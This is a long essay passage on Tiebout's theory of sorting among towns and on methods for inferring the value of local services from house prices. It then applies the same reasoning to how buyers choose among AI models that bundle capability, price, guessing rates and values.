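However, efficiency does not always make moves easier to interpret. Stiglitz describes a case with an unlimited number of people of each type and enough towns that each must take as given what people can get elsewhere. A town that offers a group slightly less than this loses the whole group, and one that offers slightly more attracts a great many newcomers. He finds that an equilibrium, if one exists, is efficient, and that residents all agree on what their town should spend, even when their tastes differ. Such a town could be efficient and still contain people with quite different tastes, so an observer could not infer a resident's tastes from where they live.

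Overall, Stiglitz is nearly as harsh as Bewley. He holds that people's choices among communities lead to efficiency "only under very special and unreasonable assumptions". There may be too many or too few towns, people may live in the wrong ones, and towns may provide the wrong goods and services. Still, he called Tiebout's insight about choice extremely important. Ordinary markets are not generally efficient either when people lack information or cannot insure against every risk, and Stiglitz thought his own analysis might greatly underestimate what decentralized government achieves.

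### Small houses in rich towns

Tiebout's theory works best if each household pays a fixed charge for a town's services, but American towns rely heavily on property taxes, which depend on the value of the house. Suppose every house in a town is worth $500,000 and the town taxes property at 2 percent a year. Each household pays $10,000, which covers the cost of its services. A family that moves into a new $100,000 house pays $2,000 for the same services. The other residents have to cover the missing $8,000 or accept worse services.

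Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, estimate how much damage this does. They model a metropolitan area with several communities and varied, mobile households, and calibrate the model by choosing parameters that fit real conditions. If towns charge a fixed amount per head, decentralized government can be efficient. With property taxes, poorer households crowd into richer communities and pay little tax because they occupy little housing. The resulting losses cancel most or all of the gains that efficient decentralization could bring, and a single central government often does better. These simulated results depend on how well the model fits real cities, but they are still awkward for Tiebout's defenders because the moving itself causes the harm in the model.

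The economist Bruce Hamilton had already proposed a solution in 1975. As *Hamilton's Benefit View* summarizes it, zoning can turn the property tax into a charge for services. If the town in the example forbids houses worth less than $500,000, every household must pay at least $10,000, so the tax works like an entry price.

Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, makes the same reply to the more recent critics. He compares an unzoned town to a commons, which anyone can enter and overuse, and argues that zoning closes it. He disputes the critics' evidence that zoning does not work well enough to do this. If he is right, Calabrese and colleagues have identified a real danger that most suburbs already guard against.

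Zoning solves one problem but makes another worse by adding housing to the bundle. Zidar notes that the residents of a zoned town must have similar preferences for housing as well as for public services. A family that wants the town's schools also has to buy a $500,000 house, so its move is harder to interpret. Parents who would pay $10,000 a year for the schools but cannot afford the house can't move there, and their absence may look like indifference to education.

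### Land that stays and mayors who keep nothing

Tiebout's theory relies on people leaving a badly run town, but they cannot take the land with them. In *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, Caplan quotes the economist David Friedman's argument that if a town's rulers raise taxes and pocket the money, people leave and land values fall. People stop leaving once the fall in land values offsets the extra tax.

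Suppose a house rents for $2,000 a month, and the rulers tax tenants $300 a month and spend the money on nothing useful. Tenants move away until the rent drops to $1,700. A tenant then pays $2,000 in total, as before, and has no more reason to leave. The landlord loses $300 a month and cannot escape the loss by moving the house. Friedman concluded that clever rulers would provide an efficient set of services and tax away the value of the land. Caplan agreed, and said he had published the same model. A full town is therefore not evidence that people approve of its taxes, because low rent may be making up for them.

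The same immobility can help the theory if whoever runs the town also owns the land. In Kanemoto's chapter *Local Public Goods*, competing developers supply public goods and collect the rents. Suppose a developer with 1,000 homes considers installing streetlights that cost $9,000 a month and are worth $12 a month to each household. The lights raise the rent on each home by $12, which brings in an extra $12,000 a month, so the developer installs them. This is the efficient decision, and the developer can make it by knowing only the rents, without knowing anyone's preferences.

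Kanemoto's result requires each developer to be very small relative to the whole economy and large numbers of households of every type. If every household is different, the developers only approximate the best outcome, and he considers it an empirical question how close they come. Unlike developers, renters who run their own town may not gain from better services, because these can raise their rents and leave them no better off. Stiglitz therefore finds that communities run by renters have no incentive to supply public goods efficiently.

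Caplan thinks the deeper problem is that officials do not profit from pleasing residents. Economists in Tiebout's tradition treat towns as perfectly competitive firms, which lose residents unless they match what other towns offer. In lecture slides, Caplan argues that a local leader's pay barely depends on performance. He compares this to an industry whose profits the government taxes at 100 percent, where firms would have little reason to cut costs.

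Conley and Wooders have a partial answer to this. Different economists have assumed that the people who run towns want to maximize profit, population or land values, and all three assumptions lead to the same outcome when small groups are effective. A mayor who only wants the town to grow would therefore do as well as an entrepreneur. But their answer does not cover the kind of mayor Caplan has in mind, who wants none of these things.

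Caplan's colleague John Hatfield defended Tiebout in *Hatfield for Tiebout*, partly by asking what counts as local. Los Angeles County has about as many people as Switzerland or Sweden, and its residents have very little in common. Tiebout's towns are small places where people want similar things, so waste in a county that large is not evidence against his theory. Hatfield also doubted Caplan's suggestion that towns could escape inefficient state and federal laws by enforcing them selectively.

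In his reply to *Hatfield for Tiebout*, Caplan argued that local governments do not take even the efficient steps the law allows. They could charge market prices for parking, and they could cut school spending drastically and let families pay for private schools. If Tiebout were right, he wrote, towns that cut school spending this way would be common, because they would appeal to rich, childless people. The school example is fairly weak, since state constitutions require public education, which limits how much a town can cut. The parking example is better, because a city that charged enough to keep a few spaces open on every block would offer something many drivers want, and according to Caplan, cities do not do this.

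## How economists infer the value of a single service

Caplan's parking example concerned something that cities fail to offer. Economists have learned more from what people pay for the things towns do offer, and this work is the strongest reply to the bundle objection. They can learn little about the value of any single service from one family's move, but they can learn much more from the prices that thousands of families pay, as long as good schools, low crime and low taxes do not always come together.

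Suppose identical houses cost $500,000 in a town with good schools and low crime, $450,000 in one with good schools and high crime, $440,000 in one with poor schools and low crime, and $390,000 in one with poor schools and high crime. Good schools add $60,000 to the price whether crime is low or high, and low crime adds $50,000 whether the schools are good or poor. If only the first and last towns existed, an observer could not tell how much of the $110,000 difference was due to schools and how much to crime.

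Bundling can even help, because it puts a price on things that are hard to sell separately. In Banzhaf's example of ecotourism, it is hard to charge people for seeing elephants in the wild, but anyone who wants to see them needs a lodge and a guide, and will pay more for a lodge with elephants nearby. Similarly, a family usually has to live in a school district to use its schools, so the price of a house there includes what buyers will pay for the schools.

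### House prices, taxes and school spending

Economists call the effect of local taxes and services on house prices capitalization, because a yearly cost or benefit turns into a change in the capital value of the house. Yinger, in *Bidding and Sorting*, sets out the arithmetic. Let R be what a year's use of the house is worth before tax, t the property tax rate, and r the discount rate, which is roughly the annual return that buyers could earn on their money elsewhere. The price V is the present value of the benefits minus the present value of the taxes:

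V = R/r − tV/r, which rearranges to V = R/(r + t).

If R is $1,400, r is 5 percent and the tax rate is 2 percent, the house sells for $20,000. If the tax rate rises to 3 percent and services stay the same, the price falls to $17,500.

Oates (1969), in *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, tested whether real prices behave like this. He studied 53 residential towns in northeastern New Jersey, all within the New York metropolitan region. He used a statistical procedure called regression to relate each town's median house value to its tax rate, school spending per pupil, distance from Manhattan, house size and age, and residents' incomes. For each attribute, the regression estimated how much house values change when that attribute changes and the others stay the same.

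House prices may affect taxes as well as being affected by them. A town full of expensive houses can raise the same money at a lower tax rate, so low taxes may result from high prices. Oates used a two-stage method to deal with this. He first predicted each town's tax rate and school spending from other facts about the town, then used these predictions in place of the actual figures.

Oates estimated that raising the tax rate from 2 to 3 percent, with no improvement in services, would lower the price of a $20,000 house by about $1,500. If buyers had taken all of the extra tax into account, the price would have fallen by about $2,260, assuming a house lasts forty years and a discount rate of 5 percent. They were therefore taking roughly two-thirds of it into account. Raising school spending from $350 to $450 per pupil added about $1,200 to the price. Oates warned that these figures were only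 orders of magnitude.

Yinger reports that nearly every later study has also found that higher taxes lower house prices and better services raise them. The size of the effects is much less certain. Researchers usually cannot estimate the share of a tax that shows up in prices separately from the discount rate. They get only the share divided by the discount rate, so they have to assume a discount rate to calculate the share. If the ratio is 10, the share is 30 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent and 50 percent at 5 percent. With a rate of 3 percent, the best studies put the share between 15 and 60 percent.

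Low estimates do not necessarily mean that buyers ignore taxes. If buyers expect the tax difference between two towns to disappear in ten years, then at a discount rate of 3 percent it should affect prices only about 26 percent as much as a permanent difference would. An observer who doesn't know what buyers expect cannot tell well-informed buyers who think taxes will converge from buyers who never looked at the tax bill.

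Services are even harder to value, because people disagree about what a better school is worth, whereas everyone will pay a dollar to avoid a dollar of tax. Researchers also disagree about how to measure school quality. Oates used spending, which Yinger considers a fairly poor measure because the same money buys better schooling in some places than in others. Later researchers often used test scores. But the most serious weakness of a regression like Oates's is that it can hold constant only the attributes that someone has recorded. If towns that spend heavily on schools also have prettier streets, and nobody has measured the streets, the estimated value of the schools will include the value of the streets.

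### Houses on either side of a boundary

Economists try to get around unrecorded attributes by comparing houses close enough together to share them. *Measuring Preferences for Local Public Goods* (Schönholzer, 2021) traces the approach to Sandra Black, who in 1999 compared house prices on either side of school attendance boundaries. Families on opposite sides of such a boundary can live in the same town and school district and pay the same taxes, while their children go to different schools.

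The researcher collects sale prices near many boundaries, adjusts for differences in the houses themselves, such as floor area and age, and calculates how much the price jumps at each boundary. Dividing the jump by the difference in test scores gives a price for school quality. In the following example, all the prices are invented. Children on one side of a boundary attend Oak School and those on the other attend Elm School, where test scores are 10 percent lower.

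| Houses compared, after adjusting for size and age | Oak side | Elm side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All houses in each school's zone | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Houses within a quarter of a mile of the boundary | $462,000 | $432,000 | $30,000 |
| Houses facing each other across the boundary street | $450,000 | $438,000 | $12,000 |

The $100,000 difference in house prices between the two zones overstates what Oak School adds, because the Oak zone also has a lake and a better shopping street. Houses close to the boundary share most of these advantages, and houses that face each other across it share almost all of them, so the $12,000 difference between facing houses is the best estimate of what the school adds.

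The $12,000 gap reflects what the school is worth to buyers who are nearly indifferent between the two sides, not what an average family would pay. Suppose there are 100 houses on each side of the street and 200 buyers. The gap has to settle at the level where half the buyers want the Oak side. Some parents on the Oak side might have paid $50,000 for the school, and a retired couple on the Elm side may not care about it at all. The observer learns only that people on the Oak side value the school at $12,000 or more and people on the Elm side at $12,000 or less.

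The method works best where boundaries cut across neighborhoods for reasons unrelated to house prices. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had such boundaries under a court-imposed desegregation plan that lasted from 1971 to 2001. The typical school drew pupils from several separate areas, so its boundaries often crossed the informal lines between segregated neighborhoods (Kane, Riegg and Staiger 2006). Houses a few hundred feet apart were often assigned to schools with very different test scores and racial compositions.

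Schönholzer applied the method on a much larger scale, to about 1.5 million houses near the boundaries of cities and school districts across the United States. He compared similar houses on the same street but under different local governments. Houses on the more expensive side of a boundary cost $42,200 more on average than houses on the cheaper side, but the difference at the boundary itself was only about $3,500. Comparing whole areas would therefore have exaggerated the value of local government about twelvefold.

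The $3,500 is still the price of a bundle, because a different local government can mean different schools, police and taxes. Schönholzer divides it further by using places where city and school district boundaries differ. Part of the city of Saratoga, California, belongs to the school district of neighboring Cupertino. Crossing from Cupertino into that part of Saratoga changes the city government but not the schools, and crossing from there into the rest of Saratoga does the reverse. With many such crossings, he could estimate the value of cities and school districts separately.

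He found that buyers paid more for school districts with higher student achievement, even after he accounted for who lived there. They also seemed to pay more for cities whose police solved more crimes, but this link did not hold after the same adjustment. Buyers appeared to value those cities mainly because their richer residents paid more of the taxes.

A boundary comparison can detect only the services that stop at the boundary. A family living just outside a city can still walk in its parks, so the parks raise house prices by about the same amount on both sides. Someone who looked only at the price difference might wrongly conclude that the parks are worthless.

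### Estimating tastes from who lives where

A price gap depends on the buyers in the middle, so economists use sorting models to learn how tastes vary across the whole population. These models combine each town's prices with information about who lives there.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three towns differ only in the quality of their services, which score 4, 6 and 9. Housing costs $10,000 a year in the worst town, $12,000 in the middle one and $18,000 in the best. Moving from the worst town to the middle one adds two points of quality for $2,000, so it is worthwhile only for households that value a point at $1,000 or more. Moving from the middle town to the best adds three points for $6,000, so it is worthwhile only for those that value a point at $2,000 or more. If 30 percent of households live in the worst town, 50 percent in the middle one and 20 percent in the best, then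 30 percent value a point at less than $1,000, 50 percent at between $1,000 and $2,000, and 20 percent at more than $2,000.

This reasoning from rejected options is the same as for the buyers of AI models, but applied to a population instead of one person. The proportions in each town show how many people have strong or weak preferences, but not exactly how strong those preferences are. To estimate their strength, economists assume that tastes follow a particular statistical distribution, such as a bell curve, and find the version that best fits the data.

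Epple and Sieg (1998), in *Estimating Equilibrium Models of Local Jurisdictions*, formally tested models of this kind. The models assume "single crossing", which means roughly that if one household would pay more than another for a small improvement in services, it would do so whatever level of services they started from. Towns can then be ranked from cheap places with poor services to expensive places with good ones. Richer households tend to live in higher-ranked towns, and so do households that care more about services than others with the same income. Epple and Sieg tested whether incomes were distributed across communities as the theory requires, and then whether house prices fitted the same pattern.

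A single ranking leaves out much of what matters to people. In *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, Bayer and McMillan (2010) point out that neighborhoods are more mixed than the simplest version of Tiebout's theory predicts. They attribute this partly to the variety of housing within a neighborhood and partly to people choosing homes for reasons other than public services. For example, a household near a good school may have moved there for a short commute.

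Bayer, Ferreira and McMillan (2007), in *A unified framework for measuring preferences for schools and neighborhoods*, dealt with this by combining a sorting model with a boundary comparison. They used confidential census records that located nearly a quarter of a million households in the San Francisco Bay Area to within a city block. In their model, each household chooses one home from many, and the weight it gives each attribute of a home can vary with the household's characteristics, such as education. They estimated the weights that best explained the households' choices. Comparing homes near school boundaries helps separate the appeal of the school from that of the surrounding area.

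They estimated that households would pay less than 1 percent more for a house when the local school's average performance was 5 percent better. This estimate was substantially below earlier ones, and amounts to less than $4,000 on a $400,000 house. They also found that much of what people seemed to pay for educated and wealthy neighbors was for other, unrecorded advantages of the places where such neighbors live.

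Bayer and colleagues also found that households disagreed about the value of educated neighbors, which a single price would have hidden. College-educated households would pay $58 a month more than other households to live in a neighborhood with 10 percent more college-educated residents. Households without a degree would want compensation to live there. The researchers could detect this disagreement because they had data on many homes and many households, including how the households differed. An observer who sees only that the parent and the novelist both bought AI model A doesn't have enough data to detect such disagreements.

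### Neighbors in the bundle

The "nice" neighbors in Tiebout's footnote are the hardest part of the bundle to separate from the rest. When a school improves, parents who care about education move near it. Their children may raise its test scores further, and other buyers may pay more to live near those parents. If the house on the Oak side costs $12,000 more, perhaps only $7,000 of that is for the school and $5,000 for the neighbors it attracted.

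Even people who live across the street from each other can differ. Schönholzer found moderately large jumps in the shares of Asian and Hispanic households at his boundaries, but no jump in the shares of Black and White households. He therefore compared buyers of the same race or ethnicity, which he inferred from their surnames. Boustan (2013) used the borders between cities and suburbs to separate what people would pay to live in a high-income suburb from what they would pay for wealthy neighbors.

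If good schools and rich neighbors always came together, no method could separate their values. A researcher could still estimate the value of the combination very precisely. That would be enough to predict house prices in the region, but not what would happen if the government sent good teachers to a poor neighborhood.

### When complete sorting removes the price effect

Oates's results became the first major evidence for Tiebout's theory, but in 1974 the economists Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar argued that the results showed something closer to the opposite. Suppose a house in a town with good schools sells for $30,000 more than it costs to provide, including the land and its share of the town's services. Developers can profit by building more houses in such towns or founding more such towns, and they will continue until the extra $30,000 disappears. Once everyone has the services they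 want, house prices no longer depend on services. On this view, Oates had found a housing market that was still adjusting or that could not adjust.

Families in a fully sorted region could care a lot about schools and still pay nothing extra for a house near a good one, because they would pay for the schools through their taxes. An observer who looked only at house prices would wrongly conclude that these families didn't care about schools.

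Partial sorting can also mislead an observer. Suppose most families want their town to spend $8,000 per pupil, but nearly all towns spend either $4,000 or $12,000. The few towns that spend $8,000 will have the most expensive houses, while prices at the two extremes may be equal. A linear regression of house prices on spending will then show no upward trend, even though families are paying a lot to get the level they want.

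Yinger treats the evidence of price effects as a reason to reject Hamilton's version of the theory, in which zoning and a flexible supply of housing remove them. The evidence weakens the claim that local governments are fully efficient, but it helps economists measure preferences, because scarcity in the places people want to live produces price differences from which economists can infer how much people want to live there.

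### Testing the theory or assuming it

A sorting model estimates the tastes that would explain people's choices, on the assumption that they chose the home they liked best among those on offer. If a family lives near a good school because a cousin found them the house, their choice will still tend to count as evidence that they value the school. A good fit therefore does not prove that people chose their homes on the basis of services.

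Banzhaf makes a similar complaint about Tiebout's critics. He says some of their empirical work assumes that zoning fails instead of testing whether it does. He also suggests that the price of a house in a zoned town has two parts, an entry charge and a price for the housing itself. If the entry charge is $50,000, it makes up a third of the price of a $150,000 house but only a tenth of the price of a $500,000 one. A researcher who assumed that good schools raise all house prices by the same percentage would underestimate what the family in the cheaper house pays for the schools.

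Still, data can contradict parts of these models. In *Interjurisdictional Sorting and Majority Rule*, Epple, Romer and Sieg (2001) added voting to a sorting model and compared it with data from the Boston area. They rejected versions with "myopic" voters, who ignore how a change in local taxes and spending will cause people to move.

Other economists have tested predictions about sorting without first estimating anyone's tastes. If people choose towns for their services, residents of the same town should be more alike in regions that have more towns to choose from. Gauzshtein and Zax (2002), in *Do Households Vote With Their Feet?*, noticed that this could happen even if nobody cares about public services. People with similar incomes already tend to live near each other, so dividing a region into smaller towns makes each town more uniform.

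To separate the two explanations, they looked at the number of local governments in a metropolitan area and the number per resident. More governments give people more choice, while more governments per resident mean each one covers fewer people. They measured how mixed a town was by the probability that two residents picked at random would differ in a trait such as education. Both explanations were partly right, which supports Tiebout but also means that a uniform suburb is weaker evidence of foot voting than it looks.

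The most damaging test covers a much longer period. In *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, Rhode and Strumpf (2003) reasoned that if people sort by public services, communities should become more different, or at least no more alike, as moving gets cheaper. Moving costs fell greatly between the mid-nineteenth century and the end of the twentieth. Rhode and Strumpf compared local policies, and traits that stand in for residents' tastes, across a sample of American municipalities and all Boston-area municipalities from 1870 to 1990, and across all American counties from 1850 to 1990. In all three datasets, the communities became more alike.

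People may still have sorted by public services during that time, but if so, other forces outweighed the effect. Growing state and federal control could have made local policies more similar, but it less easily explains why the residents became more similar too. The finding seriously weakens the case for reading a town's policies as the wishes of the people who moved there.

Boundary comparisons are less affected when people move mainly for reasons other than public services. Most families on a street may have come to the region for work, but the school can still determine which side of the street they buy on.

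### The conditions for recovering a single preference

Anyone who wants to infer the value of one attribute from people's choices among bundles, whether the bundles are towns or AI models, needs four conditions to hold:

1. Separate variation. Some bundles must differ in the attribute without differing in the same way in everything else. An accident of history, such as Saratoga's school boundary, is especially useful because buyers' tastes did not create it.
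2. Visible prices. The observer must be able to see what people give up to get more of the attribute, and the price must be free to respond to demand. If every house had to sell for $400,000, buyers would compete by waiting or by knowing the right people, and the observer would have to measure that instead.
3. Informed choosers. People must know how the options differ and have some idea whether the differences will last. A family that has never heard of the school boundary will not pay to be on the better side of it, however much it cares about schools.
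4. Many options. There must be enough bundles, and enough people choosing among them, to narrow down how much different people care. With two towns, an observer can divide the population into two groups at most, and each group may contain people who want very different things.

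## How AI providers join values to capability and price

AI models meet the first of these conditions, separate variation, only if providers can change one attribute without changing the rest. Sometimes they can't, because the training that produces one attribute also produces another. Those attributes stay joined, whatever customers want, until someone finds a better training method. In other cases, a provider could sell two attributes separately but chooses to sell them together, and customers can get them separately as soon as one provider decides to offer them that way.

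### From pretraining to default settings

Training begins with pretraining, in which an AI model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The Chinese company Moonshot pretrained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2*. Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, so it strongly affects capability. The developer also chooses the model's size, which affects what it costs to run. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps the cost down. Pretraining also influences values somewhat, because some attitudes appear in the text more often than others.

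Post-training comes next and does the most to determine values. It also raises capability, so this is the stage where technique can join the two most tightly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot built this AI model on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and changed mainly the post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent to 8.3 percent, while the share of hacking tasks the AI model could complete rose from 33.3 percent to 81 percent. Anyone who upgraded to get fewer false claims also got an AI model with much more hacking skill.

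Many providers also write down how their AI models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. These guidelines concern values, and they take effect only when the provider grades answers against them in post-training or gives the AI model standing instructions based on them before each conversation. A provider can rewrite a rule about political questions in an afternoon without changing capability or price, but retraining the AI model to follow the new rule takes longer.

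Safety filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. They determine much of what users experience as an AI model's readiness to refuse. They can also remove useful capability, since a filter that stops a criminal from writing an exploit may stop a security researcher too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two products as the same underlying AI model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Everyone can use Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

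Fable and Mythos show that Anthropic can separate refusals from capability and price. But Anthropic decides who may use each model. A company that uses Fable may be happy with the model's refusals, or it may not qualify for Mythos.

AI providers make a commercial decision to join capability to price through subscription tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company planned at the model's release to offer it to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. The tiers affect values indirectly, because someone who pays for a higher tier to get a more capable model also gets that model's dispositions, whether or not they wanted them.

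Providers also choose the default settings. Many AI models have an effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering and affects both capability and cost. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores AI models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of capability. The firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's Neon scores 61 at its top effort setting and costs $6.44 per test task. One setting lower, it scores about 60 and costs less than $3.88, so the extra point costs at least $2.50 a task. Users can change some defaults, but those who don't get whatever the provider picked.

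A provider can set its price per token freely, but what customers pay also depends on how many tokens the AI model uses, which training partly determines. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per output token as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but a test task costs more than three times as much with Fable ($26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) as with Carbon ($7.76).

### Why Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking

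Kimi K3.1 Pro would have gained even more hacking skill if Moonshot had not deliberately limited it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the simulated environments in which the model practices tasks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want to extend what freely available AI models could do in a cyberattack.

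A provider that runs an AI model on its own servers can put a filter in front of it or withdraw it. Moonshot cannot do either once people have downloaded the weights, so it had to build the restriction into the training. This training technique joins values to capability, because Moonshot made the model safer to publish by making it less capable.

According to Constantin's article, Moonshot also tested a version trained without the cuts. In an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the released version failed twice as often.

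The cut affects everyone who uses the AI model. Anthropic can give Mythos to a hospital's security team and withhold it from a stranger, but a skill missing from published weights is missing for both. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models can improve security because more organizations can use them to check their own software, but those organizations lose the same nine and a half points as the attackers.

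Hacking skill may be easier to separate from ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to preserve general coding skill, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI models that write and run code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent. These scores suggest that cutting hacking skill did not badly damage K3.1 Pro's general coding, though it might have scored higher without the cuts.

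If customers could choose between the two versions, which have one deliberate difference, their choices would help show whether they minded the cut. However, Moonshot released only one. Customers could compare K3.1 Pro with K3, but K3 was far worse at hacking and at much else. They could also compare K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test, but that model comes from a different company and differs in many other ways. Sales of K3.1 Pro are therefore almost no evidence of whether customers minded the cut.

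### How often AI models guess

A disposition does not have to rise and fall with capability. One that Artificial Analysis measures is how often an AI model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm asks difficult factual questions and sets aside the ones the AI model gets right. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of the remainder that the AI model answers incorrectly instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

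incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial + unattempted answers).

The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort, which was the highest setting available on Argon at its release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The settings therefore differ, but both are at or near the top of what each provider offered.

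Opus and Carbon are almost equally capable, with overall scores of 59 and 60. On 1,000 of the firm's questions, Carbon would give about 580 right answers and about 46 wrong ones. Opus would give roughly 650 right answers, judging by its published net score, but about 175 wrong ones. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer Opus because it gets more right, while someone who can't check may prefer Carbon because a much larger share of its answers are correct.

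Guessing depends partly on how developers mark their AI models' work. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to train AI models to attempt every question. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right gains a fifth of a point on average. Now suppose a wrong answer loses a point. A guess with a probability p of being right is then worth

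p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it pays only if p is above one half. Developers can choose which of these marking schemes to train for, which makes guessing look more like a decision than a technical necessity. The firm also noted that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features, so a low guessing rate on factual questions doesn't require an AI model that is timid about everything.

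OpenAI has shown that the rate can fall sharply without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and found no drop in accuracy.

The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2 percent the same day. A customer who read OpenAI's figure would have had a very different idea of what they were buying from one who read Artificial Analysis' figure.

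### A menu of four AI models

The following menu uses each AI model's capability score on the Intelligence Index, its standard price per million output tokens and its guessing rate. The figures date from October and November 2026.

| AI model and effort setting | Capability score | Price | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 62 | $40 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | $10 | 55% |
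| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | $20 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | $20 | 4% |

Buyers choosing from this menu can't get Astra's capability with Carbon's guessing rate, Carbon's capability with Argon's rate of 4 percent, or an AI model at Sol's price that seldom guesses. The lack of that last option would matter to a small business that answers customers' factual questions and can't afford to pay someone to check the answers.

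The gaps may have different causes. Carbon is more capable than Argon but guesses more, and the two figures alone don't establish whether Google had to accept the extra guessing to get the extra capability. The lack of a cheap model that seldom guesses looks more like a commercial decision, or a sign that no provider on the menu has yet tried hard to make one. New releases can also close a gap within weeks. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in mid-November, scores a point higher than Carbon and costs $15 per million output tokens, though its announcement gives no guessing rate.

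Argon and Carbon have the same price and provider, so a user who chooses Argon over Carbon gives up ten points of capability for seven points less guessing. If a point of capability is worth c to this user and a point less guessing is worth g, then 7g ≥ 10c, so g is at least 1.4 times c. Even this comparison assumes that the user had a choice, and Google at first offered both AI models only to selected users.

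Other choices are much harder to interpret, because guessing rates on this menu differ far more between providers than within them. An OpenAI customer who moves from Sol to Astra goes from 55 percent to 59 percent, so that choice is hardly about guessing. To get a low rate they have to move to Google, which also changes the app, the refusals and everything else that comes with the provider. Astra also leads Artificial Analysis' tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes. A designer might choose it for the 3D scenes despite its guessing, and that reason would not be reflected in a capability score that averages nine other tests.

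The capability score is itself a small bundle, since Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5 percent of the Index's weight to avoiding wrong guesses. If the firm scores that part as 100 minus the guessing rate, Argon gets about 2.75 points more than Astra from its lower guessing rate alone. A researcher who used both columns of the table to estimate what customers want would count some of the guessing twice.

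### Differences in moral and political values

Unlike guesses, answers to moral and political questions often can't be checked against a correct one, so researchers use surveys designed for people. In 2026 The Economist gave 25 AI models the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes the magazine's explanation that the survey places people on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from concern with economic security and safety to concern with personal freedom, or "self-expression".

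The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reports that most of the AI models fell in the self-expression half but were far apart within it. Training choices were a better predictor of a model's position than which company made it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 gave very similar answers, while R1 and DeepSeek's later V4 Flash were far apart. A customer who stays with DeepSeek because they like R1's outlook may therefore lose it at the next release.

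The values an AI model expresses can also depend on the language a person writes in, so two people can pay the same price for the same AI model and get different values. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 items from the same survey to four AI models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They found large differences between the AI models, but the answers clustered more by language than by AI model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

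An AI model's survey answers are only a rough guide to what it does for its users. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT* (2026), a study of older AI models, found more pluralism about values in how chatbots think than in how they behave. Pluralism also varied substantially between chatbots. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic and ChatGPT 4o the least. Tunguz says that an AI model's worldview is invisible when it writes code but affects work such as hiring and policy analysis. A programmer's choice of AI model is therefore poor evidence of the worldview they want.

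### Changing the bundle after purchase

A provider can replace a model while customers are still paying for it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Sol after a week and replaced it with a new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The token price stayed the same, the capability score rose by 4 points and the guessing rate fell from 60 percent to 54 percent. Customers had not chosen these changes, though few would object to them.

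Later upgrades were more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and costs 20 percent less per token, but its guessing rate is 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for the earlier version in October. A customer who upgrades may accept more guessing in exchange for the capability and lower price, or may never find out that the guessing increased.

Prices can change just as quickly while the AI model stays the same. Google launched Carbon at half price, with the discount due to end on November 30. The price of a million output tokens would then rise from $10 to $20.

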